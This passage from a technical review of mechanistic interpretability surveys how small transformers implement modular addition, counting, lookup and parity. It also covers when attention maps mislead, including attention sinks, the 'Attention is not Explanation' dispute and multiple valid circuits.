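The MLP therefore has to recognise the line whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from its neurons. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t also doubles the angle, which turns w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and the method based on products the Clock. For one circle, the two methods predict these logits for a candidate c:

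| Method | Logit |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos w(a + b − c) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos w(a + b − c) |

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is a weakness. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so on a clock face 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 all have the same midpoint although their sums differ. The model compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

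The errors on a single circle appeared at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is good evidence that the constant-attention model uses something close to the Pizza method.

Zhong and colleagues then trained models that mixed learned attention with constant attention. The larger the share of learned attention, the more the models tended towards the Clock rather than the Pizza, and wider models needed a larger share to favour the Clock. But after several attempts, the researchers also found a Pizza in a model with a width of 1,024 and ordinary attention, so a model that can vary its attention may still learn a method that works without varying it.

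Later work disagrees about how fundamental this difference is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that both methods can coexist in one network, though Zhong's group described such hybrids only as possible. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reject the division. They grouped the neurons that belong to the same representation, compared the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that models with uniform attention and models with trainable attention implement the same algorithm.

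The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compared logits and how they respond to small changes in each embedding, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the geometry of whole groups of neurons. Two models could match in geometry and still differ in which sums they do worst on. Either way, varying attention is not necessary for modular addition.

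### Grids of embeddings

In Muşat (2024), *Clustering and Alignment*, "grid" means an arrangement of embedding vectors, which differs from its meaning in this text. Muşat trained a very small model to add modulo 17, again with constant attention, and gave each number a two-dimensional embedding. The 17 embeddings formed circles or grids when plotted as points. These grids can't be attention patterns, because the model's attention map is the same for every input.

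A grid of embeddings helps because adding two points adds their coordinates. Suppose that one step to the right always adds 3 to the number and one step up always adds 5, modulo 17. The coordinates of E_a + E_b then determine a + b modulo 17, and the MLP only has to learn which number belongs to each place. (The steps of 3 and 5 are invented.)

Grids with fewer irregularities had higher accuracy on new pairs, and circles did better on average than other arrangements. In one set of 100 training runs, the 18 that formed circles averaged 60.4% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for the others. With 17 numbers there are only 153 distinct pairs, and Muşat held back a fifth of them for testing. Each run's accuracy is therefore measured on about 31 sums, which makes any single result less reliable than the comparison between many runs.

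### Counting by comparison or by inventory

In modular addition, the MLP can do work that attention would otherwise do. The same is true in counting, where it is easier to measure what this requires. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to output, at each position, how often its token occurs in the whole sequence. For `A B D D B B`, the output should be 1 3 2 2 3 3. The models have one head, full attention and no position embeddings, and most of the experiments use sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32.

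With flat attention, a model can count by keeping an inventory in the MLP, with one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. Assume that the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the values are copies of them. At a position that holds B, the residual stream after attention is

e_B + (1/6)(e_A + 3e_B + 2e_D) = 0.17 e_A + 1.5 e_B + 0.33 e_D

Each token's neuron subtracts 1 from that token's coefficient and replaces a negative result with 0. Only the neuron for B remains active, at 0.5, and multiplying that value by the length of 6 gives 3. The position's own embedding, which the residual stream carries past the attention head, determines which token is counted.

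A model can also count by comparing tokens in the attention layer, but the softmax makes this harder. If each B attends only to the Bs, the head writes e_B whether there are three Bs with weight 1/3 each or one B with weight 1, so its output doesn't depend on the count. If the head is less selective, the share of attention on the Bs does depend on their number. But the head writes this share along e_B, and the shares for other tokens along other directions, so the MLP again needs a neuron for each token.

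A marker at the start of the sequence solves this problem. If the marker and the matching tokens get equal scores and all others get almost no weight, the marker's weight is 1/2 for one copy, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. The marker's embedding is the same whichever token the model is counting, so a single neuron can read the count. In the trained model that Behrens and colleagues examined, matching tokens get less weight than others, so the marker's weight should still encode the count, but by rising with it instead of falling.

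When the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, the method depends on how the first layer mixes them:

| Mixing in the first layer | MLP neurons needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| attention with softmax and a start marker | 1 | comparison |
| attention without softmax | 1 | comparison |
| attention with softmax, no marker | 32 | inventory |
| the same weights for every input | 32 | inventory |

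Behrens and colleagues proved that weights exist for each of these solutions, and the accuracy of the trained models largely followed the same pattern. A model with input-independent attention weights reached 100%. Its map was close to flat, with about 0.16 on each token's own position and 0.09 on every other. The model with softmax attention and no marker reached 99.47%. Its map highlights matching tokens, but this comparison is apparently not enough for counting, since this type of model performs poorly when the MLP has only one neuron.

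Behrens and colleagues also gave the trained MLPs artificial mixtures of embeddings. In the inventory models, the predicted count depended mainly on the current token's share of the mixture, as it must if the account above is correct. In the model with a start marker, it depended on the marker's share. But they could not establish which method a model uses when it has enough neurons for either, and it may combine the two.

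## How does training produce these patterns, and do they recur elsewhere?

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the loss, which depends only on the model's predictions and not on its attention maps. Training therefore raises a first-layer head's score for a position only if more attention to that position would improve a prediction. In most models with several layers, the improvement also requires a later layer that uses what the head retrieves.

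### Why the parent token gains weight first

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) analysed this process for a family of artificial sequences. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, gives each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence has its own random table π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a parent with token s has a child with token s′. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what its child would be.

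Because π changes with every sequence, the model has to estimate it from the parent–child pairs in the input. If every position's parent is the one just before it, an induction head can do this. If only the even positions have parents, the input is a list of pairs, much like an edge list without commas.

For any hidden graph of this kind, two layers can solve the task much as an induction head would. The first-layer head copies each position's parent token instead of the preceding token, and the second-layer head averages the tokens at all matching positions.

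Nichani and colleagues trained attention-only models with two layers and one head per layer. The heads wrote to separate parts of the residual stream, which made the weights easier to read. Of the four score tables in the first layer, only the position–position table grew, and it converged to the parent relation of the hidden graph. This happened for several hidden graphs.

To explain the result, they simplified the model until only two tables could change: the position–position table in the first layer and a token–token table in the second. They trained the first layer before the second. It started with scores of zero, and the second layer had a weak preference, β₀, for matching identical tokens. Apart from a small error, each step of gradient descent then changes the score of position i for position j in proportion to

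β₀ Aᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖ gᵢₖ)

where A is the current attention map and

gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ π(s′|s) / μ(s′) · P(xⱼ = s, xᵢ = s′) ] − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, E averages over the random tables π, and μ(s′) is the overall frequency of s′ under π. A score rises if its g is above the weighted average for its row and falls if it is below.

When j is the parent of i, g equals the χ² mutual information between their tokens, which is zero if the tokens are independent and grows as they become more dependent. For any other j, g is at most the average of i's mutual information with its parent and i's mutual information with j. Every other earlier position is connected to i only through i's parent, so its mutual information with i can't exceed the parent's. The parent therefore has the highest g.

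Take an invented example with two symbols, where each position's parent is the one before it. In half the sequences, each token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. At the start of training, position 5 spreads its attention evenly, and the formula gives these values:

| Position 5 attends to | g | g minus the row average |
|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 0 | −0.21 |
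| position 2 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| position 3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| position 4 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| itself | 0 | −0.21 |

Position 3 matches position 5 in 82% of cases in both kinds of sequence. It is informative about position 5, but copying it would not help the second layer distinguish the two kinds. Copying position 4 helps most, so that position's score rises fastest. The factor Aᵢⱼ then widens the gap, because the scores of positions with more attention receive larger updates.

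If a position has no parent, g is zero for every position it could attend to, so its scores hardly change and its attention stays even. The same map can therefore contain sharp rows that training produced and flat rows that remain from initialization.

Nichani and colleagues prove that the weight on the parent ends up within order 1/T of 1, where T is the sequence length. The proof assumes unlimited data, one parent per token and training in two stages. It also requires the second layer to give matches more weight initially, since this gradient would vanish if β₀ = 0. The theorem explains why attention concentrates on the correct position once the model has this structure, and the experiments show that training can produce the structure on its own.

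In further experiments, each token had two or three parents, and the first layer had one head per parent. Each head learned to attend to a different parent. Nichani and colleagues have no proof of how heads that start out alike come to attend to different parents.

### Memorised pairs and induction heads

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that covers tasks such as induction and multi-step lookup, in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks of tokens. The theory doesn't require training in stages. With blocks of two tokens, a first-layer head can learn combinations of only four rules: attend to the same token, to a fixed partner of the token, to the same position, or to the previous position.

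If the weights start as a combination of such rules, gradient descent keeps them in that form. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers are then enough to describe the query–key products and the output matrix. The proof assumes that token pairs are interchangeable, that blocks appear at random offsets, that all embeddings are at right angles to one another, and that the value matrices are fixed. It doesn't show that a model with ordinary random weights approaches this form, but in the experiments the weights did move towards it.

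Four of the 28 numbers accounted for most of the learning. Three form an induction head, one each in the first layer, the second layer and the output matrix. The fourth lets the model memorise a fixed partner for the current token. When Musat and colleagues allowed only these four to change, training followed a similar course.

The model memorised partners first, and this slowed down the induction head. Let f_r be the share of queries with rare tokens, which have no partner to memorise, and f_v the share of the other queries where the correct answer differs from the usual partner. Once the model has memorised the partners, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to about

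f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its former size. If both shares are 10%, only 19% remains, because the model already answers the other 81% of queries correctly. This may help explain why varied data favoured general matching in the experiments of Li and Webb, though their task and models were different. Repeating the relevant block several times in the context has the opposite effect and increases the gradient roughly in proportion to the number of copies, as long as most of the context is irrelevant.

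### Learning to add before learning to look up

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained both layers together on a task that combines lookup with addition modulo 59. A typical input is

`c 1 PAD f 17 a 42 PAD + f 19 =`

where `PAD` is filler and the answer is 36, because f is 17. The model has two layers with one head each, and an MLP only in the second. It reached over 98% accuracy on sums with no, one or two variables.

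In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, and the `=` attends to the two items in the sum. The second-layer head can then match the `f` copied to the `=` with the `f` copied to 17 and retrieve the 17. The MLP adds the two numbers.

The links from numbers to variables come from several patterns in the weights rather than a single previous-token rule, although they look like the work of a previous-token head. In the token–token table, numbers have higher scores for variables. The positions used for assignments also have higher scores for variables, and the position–position scores are generally higher for more recent positions. Exoo and colleagues compared only positions where a variable can occur, and the one just before the number always scored highest. On valid inputs, attending to the most recent variable is therefore the same as attending to the previous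 token.

The model learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 training steps. By then, a probe at the number assigned to a variable could identify that variable's name with about 80% accuracy. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the `=` began to attend to variables as well as numbers, the second layer began to match variables reliably, and accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the model learned to handle the variable `b` as the second item in the sum, which never occurred in its training data.

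This order fits the idea that the first layer learns what later layers can use, since retrieving the right number helps only if the model can add it. Exoo and colleagues prove a related result, that a single gradient step can make the second layer match variables. The proof assumes the first layer and the addition are already in place, so it doesn't explain how the first layer forms. They analysed one run in depth. A second run showed similar jumps at different times, but in that run the late problem involved the variable `k` as the first item.

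### Three models trained on the same task

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, compared complete circuits from separate runs. The input contains pairs such as `a b`, `b c` and `c d`, mixed with pairs from three other chains. Given `a`, the model has to return `b`, `c` and `d`. Each symbol gets a new random vector in every input, so the model can't memorise the pairs.

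Muşat trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer, traced their circuits from the attention maps and checked them with ablations. In all three, the first useful head connected the two members of each pair, so later heads could find the second member by matching the first. The circuits otherwise differed greatly. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough, and most of the models' other heads did nothing useful.

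Three runs is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier explanation of why lookup starts with joining pairs. After that step, the model can follow the chain in several ways, and the loss does little to favor any one of them.

The first useful head can be deeper than the first layer. In a 24-layer model trained on chains of four steps, the induction circuit used layers 14 and 21. It appeared abruptly after 450 epochs (passes through the training data). Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then reused it to retrieve the next tokens in the chain.

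The loss for these models counted every token in the chain. When Muşat counted only the last token, none of 64 models with one to eight layers learned chains of three steps. He suggests that counting the intermediate answers lets a model learn one head at a time. Otherwise, joining pairs would improve the loss only after the model had also learned all the later steps.

Musat and colleagues studied which layers an induction head uses in a smaller model, with three layers and one head per layer. The head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and the initial weights determined which of these circuits the model learned. Large initial weights in a circuit's own parts did not reliably predict that the model would learn it, because the circuits compete and one can hold back another. If the model learns the circuit in layers 2 and 3, it joins its pairs without a previous-token diagonal in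 the first layer.

One-layer models don't have this source of variation. Qiu and colleagues trained their multiplication model with different random seeds and optimisers, and report that it converged to a consistent algorithm.

### Iteration heads

Some tasks require the model to update a running result. In *Iteration Head* (2024), Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues trained models to write out every intermediate result. For parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd, a sequence might be

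`1 0 1 1 end 1 1 0 1`

where each digit after `end` is the running parity. To write the third result, the model needs the second result, which is its current token, and the third input digit. The distance back to that digit depends on the length of the input.

A two-layer model with one head per layer solves this by locating the `end` token. In the first layer, every position from `end` onward attends to that token and copies its position, which makes a vertical stripe in the attention map. In the example, `end` is at position 5 and the current token is at position 7, so the next digit to read is at 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second-layer head attends to position 3, and its map shows a diagonal. The researchers call this two-layer circuit an iteration head.

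To test this interpretation, researchers replaced both attention maps with ideal versions, and accuracy stayed perfect. Removing the attention to `end` in the first layer, or to the correct digit in the second, reduced performance to near chance. For inputs of the same length, the maps hardly changed when the digits were different.

The researchers then varied the embedding width and the maximum input length, with one run per combination. The first layer almost always learned to attend to `end`, except when the inputs were very short. The second layer varied more, especially in narrow models, where subtracting positions is harder. In one variant, the first layer also copied the previous digit at each input position, so the second layer only had to attend to every other position.

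The circuit transferred between tasks. Models trained only on parity took about 1,000 epochs to learn it, while models that first spent 200 epochs on an easier task learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs in total. In the easier task, each step multiplies the running result by the next number and adds 1, modulo 11. Both training times are averages over 100 runs.

A second experiment is better evidence that the attention heads themselves carried over. After training a model to copy its input, the researchers retrained only the second layer's MLP on parity, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. This shows that a circuit learned for one task can serve another, but not that training on parity alone would produce it. A one-layer model also learned to write the running parity, so the task doesn't require an iteration head.

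### Abstract rules in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B, an open language model. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, and the model completed 95% correctly. The researchers describe three types of head, and Li and Webb looked for the same types in their small model:

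| Type of head in Llama3-70B | Where it attends | In the small model |
|---|---|---|
| symbol abstraction, early layers | from the third item of an example to the earlier copy | found in the first layer |
| symbolic induction, middle layers | from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example | different mechanism |
| retrieval, late layers | from the end of the prompt to the token that should come next | different mechanism |

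The symbol abstraction heads in the two models match in their effects and outputs as well as their attention maps. In both models, patching these heads between prompts with different rules changed the answer as expected, and their outputs depended mainly on the rule. Yang and colleagues propose that the heads write the position of the matching item within its example, and the first-layer formula suggests the same for the small model.

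The correspondence is only partial. The heads in Llama3-70B retain some information about the token, and their attention is more focused in the second example than in the first. Token matching alone would not explain that difference, so these heads may also use what the model has learned from the first example.

The small model seems to use a rotation in the residual stream instead of the other two types. At the last position, it stores the two new tokens in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B. Over the following layers, the rule determines whether these subspaces rotate, so that the correct token ends up in the subspace used for the output. The evidence comes from plots of the internal vectors and from linear probes, so it is less direct than the evidence for the heads. Li and Webb gave their model only one complete example, so it may not have needed a separate step for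 comparing examples.

In Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues ablated the heads of each type in order of their patching scores. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads for a similar effect.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads, despite their name. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.13 with ordinary induction scores and 0.82 with scores for heads known to carry a summary of the current task.

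### Matching by sound, meaning or list position

Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while those in the middle layers can match tokens that are merely related. One such head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature represents the "ea" sound, and the main key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would.

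Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Some match positions in lists, so the first item of one list attends to the first item of another. Like an induction head in a small model, these heads all continue an earlier pattern, but they use different criteria for a match.

A match can also reduce attention. In 98% of 185 sentences that each named a country, four of its cities and one foreign city, another head attended most from the country to the foreign city. Its query vectors for countries pointed away from the key vectors of their own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for other cities. On ordinary text, this avoidance of matches explained only part of the head's behaviour.

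A similar joining of parts occurs in an early layer. The tokenizer splits 1776 into `1` and `776`, and one head attends from the second part to the first. The head does the same for long words such as "interpretability". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Its query, key and output vectors form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head probably has three separate functions. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that its attention maps had not revealed.

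### Similar maps and similar functions

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how often attention maps recur when the same language model is trained again. For most model designs, they trained 50 copies with different random seeds. They compared each head's maps with those of every head in the same layer of another copy and took the highest average cosine similarity. In an eight-layer model, this similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

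Cosine similarity can be high for very different heads, so this doesn't establish that first-layer heads recur almost perfectly. Under a causal mask, a perfectly flat map and a perfect previous-token map have a similarity of 0.68 on five tokens and 0.30 on 50. This drop may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability with longer prompts. Heads in the early layers also resembled one another within the same model, so a good match was easier to find. The measure ignores the value and output matrices, so it can't show whether heads with matching maps write the same information.

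Using the AdamW optimiser, which keeps the weights smaller, instead of Adam also made the maps considerably more similar across copies. Training choices that have little effect on accuracy can therefore change how often a map recurs.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares heads' attention profiles with their contributions to a task. During training, the attention profiles of its "novelty heads" became more like their final form, but the heads' role in the computations tested did not grow correspondingly.

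The "repetition heads" in Llama-3.1-70B seemed better candidates for a causal role. Heads with a stronger repetition profile tended to represent abstract patterns more clearly (correlation 0.45), and removing the 130 strongest repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. But after this removal, a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy, so the repetition heads helped in some way other than supplying the pattern.

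## When does a clear attention pattern mislead?

An attention map can be sharp, regular and stable across inputs and still suggest a false explanation of how the model works. The balanced-brackets task is a good example, because for some models we can prove which maps would solve it.

### Many maps for one task

In a string with several types of bracket, such as `( [ ] )`, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A conventional program would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top determines which type can close next. Researchers had already found heads that attend to this bracket, and had worked out by hand how a model could solve the task by attending to it.

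Wen, Liu and colleagues asked whether a model that solves the task must have such a map in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They considered two-layer models whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. They proved that such a model can predict optimally on strings of any length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second layer's attention output.

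This makes sense, because a pair that has already closed has no effect on what can come next. If a head gives an opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner, their contributions cancel when the partner's value vector is −3 times the opening bracket's. The value vectors stay the same whichever position attends to them, so the ratio of the two weights must stay the same too. In terms of scores, any two closing brackets q and r must satisfy

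(h_q − h_r)ᵀ W (h_open − h_close) = 0

where h is the first layer's output at a bracket, W combines the second layer's query and key matrices, and "open" and "close" are a matched pair.

The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string, which doesn't change the correct answer. If each pair made a nonzero net contribution to the attention output, enough copies would outweigh the other contributions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the attention output to a fixed length in this model, would then shrink the contribution of the last open bracket towards zero, and the model could no longer determine which type of bracket to close.

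The condition fixes the ratio of weights within each pair but leaves the rest of the map free. Wen and colleagues also proved that it is sufficient, given suitable value vectors and a large enough MLP. Even a flat map will do. Take the string `( [ ]` after a start marker, and suppose that `(` writes the vector b₁, `[` writes b₂, `]` writes −b₂ and the marker writes nothing. The average is

(b₁ + b₂ − b₂) / 4 = b₁ / 4

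so only the open bracket remains, and the MLP can work out that `)` is the bracket that can close next. A flat first layer can supply the depth by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one (here 1/4) and dividing by the marker's share of the attention (also 1/4). In experiments, models with flat attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

Training might still favour stack-like maps, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of the second-layer maps did not pick out the top of the stack, and they varied with the random seed, the position encoding and the learning rate.

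To measure this variation, the researchers summed the squared differences between two models' maps for the same 16-bracket string. Across 40 random initialisations, the average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. Random maps are a weak baseline here because they spread their weight over many positions, which makes them fairly similar to one another. If two heads each put all their weight on a single position, but not the same one, they differ by 2 in that row alone, so two maps with a total difference of 2.20 could still agree a good deal. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

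Their copying task shows more directly how a first-layer attention map can mislead. A one-layer model had to output the same brackets it received, and it did so with more than 90% accuracy. The model doesn't need attention for this task, because the bracket to copy is already in the residual stream at its own position. Its head still seemed to attend only to closing brackets, a pattern that looks meaningful but may not affect the output. Ablating the head would show whether it does.

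A single weight matrix, viewed alone, can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues prove that two Transformers can share any one weight matrix and still compute different things. Their construction starts from a large random Transformer and deletes entries until what remains approximates the desired model.

These results limit what one can infer from a single component, and Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work on whole circuits. The bracket theorem itself describes a property shared by all the perfect models it covers, but seeing that property requires looking at the attention weights and value vectors together. In a one-layer model without an MLP, the score and output tables and the direct path from the embeddings account for the entire computation, so this ambiguity disappears.

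### Bright cells that carry little

Suppose a head reads from two tokens in an edge list, a comma and a node. The output matrix is already included in the value vectors here, and the numbers are invented:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| `7` | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.400 |

The heat map shows a head that attends to commas, but the node contributes about nine times as much to its output.

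In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this contribution instead of the weight. They applied the measure to BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT places a separator marker after each paragraph, and many heads attend to it strongly. An earlier study had found that changing the weight on this marker hardly affected BERT's predictions.

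A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Heads that gave the separator more weight tended to have shorter value vectors for it (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary tokens (−0.06). Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around the mean. For most tokens, the weight is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of the contribution. The main exceptions are the markers and punctuation that often form the brightest stripes.

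Heads have a reason to do this. A head with nothing to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a value vector near zero is a harmless place. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single-layer head on a toy task in which it had to suppress its output for certain queries, and the length of one token's value vector approached zero. The paper also proves that a strongly concentrated sink needs a small value vector. If the sink gets a weight of 1 − ε, no other value vector is longer than M, and the output must be no longer than δ, then

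‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εM) / (1 − ε)

With a weight of 0.95, M = 2 and δ = 0.1, the sink's vector can have a length of at most 0.21.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax attention has to form a sink in a task where the head must do nothing until a trigger appears. Replacing the softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero removes this need. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several studies of larger models that found unusually small value vectors at sink tokens. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two models hardly reduced their performance.

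But the model sometimes uses a stripe at a marker. In the parity models, the stripe at `end` supplied a position that the next layer needed, and in one of the counting models the weight on the start marker probably encoded the count. For a first-layer head, one can easily check this by calculating W_OV e and W_OV p for the marker directly from the weights.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores direction. In the bracket construction, matched brackets can have long value vectors and substantial attention weights, but their contributions add up to zero. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later component uses.

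### The "Attention is not Explanation" dispute

Before most of this work on small Transformers, researchers argued about how to interpret attention in recurrent networks for text. These networks usually had one attention step just before the output, and people often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with the highest weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two assumptions behind this practice. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and shifting them to different words should change the prediction.

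Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. One of the other measures uses gradients, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each word. In the recurrent networks, its average rank correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

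Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for new attention weights. These weights were chosen separately for each text, independently of the part of the model that calculates them, so the search hadn't produced a model that would attend that way. They also argued that an explanation isn't wrong just because another one is possible.

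The first test retrained the model with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. On a news classification task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so finding other weights that also work on this dataset shows very little. On a task that identifies diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. These are the F1 scores:

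| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives on three of the four tasks. On the anemia task, the alternatives worked just as well, so Jain and Wallace's concern still applies there.

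The main criticism in "Attention is not Explanation" applies less to first-layer heads than to later ones, because first-layer heads read embeddings that haven't yet been mixed across positions. The paper suggests that its weak correlations between attention weights and other measures of word importance may have arisen because the recurrent network had already mixed information from the whole text into each position, so the weight on a position no longer measured attention to its word alone. In networks that passed on each word's embedding without mixing, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

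The argument about alternative weights also applies to symbolic models, but its strength depends on the task. Modular addition works with constant attention, so the learned weights can hardly be the only ones that work. But the two-layer parity models did need to attend to the correct digit. The test with equal weights also applies to symbolic models, and it takes little compute on a small one.

Part of the dispute doesn't apply to studies of circuits. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides wanted to know how important each input word was to one prediction, and that other methods exist for that purpose. Someone who studies a first-layer head usually wants to know what information it moves and where. A head can move a node's identity reliably even if its weights poorly rank the tokens by their importance to the answer.

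### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Testing a whole circuit avoids relying on one attention map, but more than one circuit may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many do. They trained networks without attention on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to check nearly every candidate circuit.

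An invented network shows how a circuit can have two interpretations. Let s be the sum of the inputs. One neuron outputs s, the other outputs 2s − 1 or 0, whichever is larger, and the network's answer is 3 times the first minus 2 times the second:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR means "OR but not AND". We can say that the first neuron computes OR, because its value is above 0 when at least one input is 1, and that the second computes AND, because its value is above 1 only when both inputs are 1. But we can also swap these labels by changing the thresholds between low and high values, and both interpretations fit every row of the table.

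An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. If we keep the first neuron at 1 and replace the second neuron's value with 3, the answer is 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0. The first interpretation predicts this, since OR and AND are now both true. The second predicts 1, so it is wrong about how the network works.

Méloux and colleagues found that such interventions can leave more than one interpretation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then labelled the neurons with logic gates. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two XOR algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps, requiring that swapping these values between inputs always had the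 effect expected from the algorithm. 159 matches passed this test, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the count, at least for up to four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

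The first search counts every part that works, so adding a harmless connection to a circuit creates another circuit. These totals therefore don't mean that the networks contain thousands of unrelated mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity, such as by choosing the smallest circuit, didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria that would account for every state of the network and justify leaving components out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it.

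Later studies also found multiple circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports them in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. For one set of neurons, zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" only when circuits work equally well and share few connections. The degree of overlap matters more than the number of circuits, because two circuits that differ by one connection may support the same explanation.

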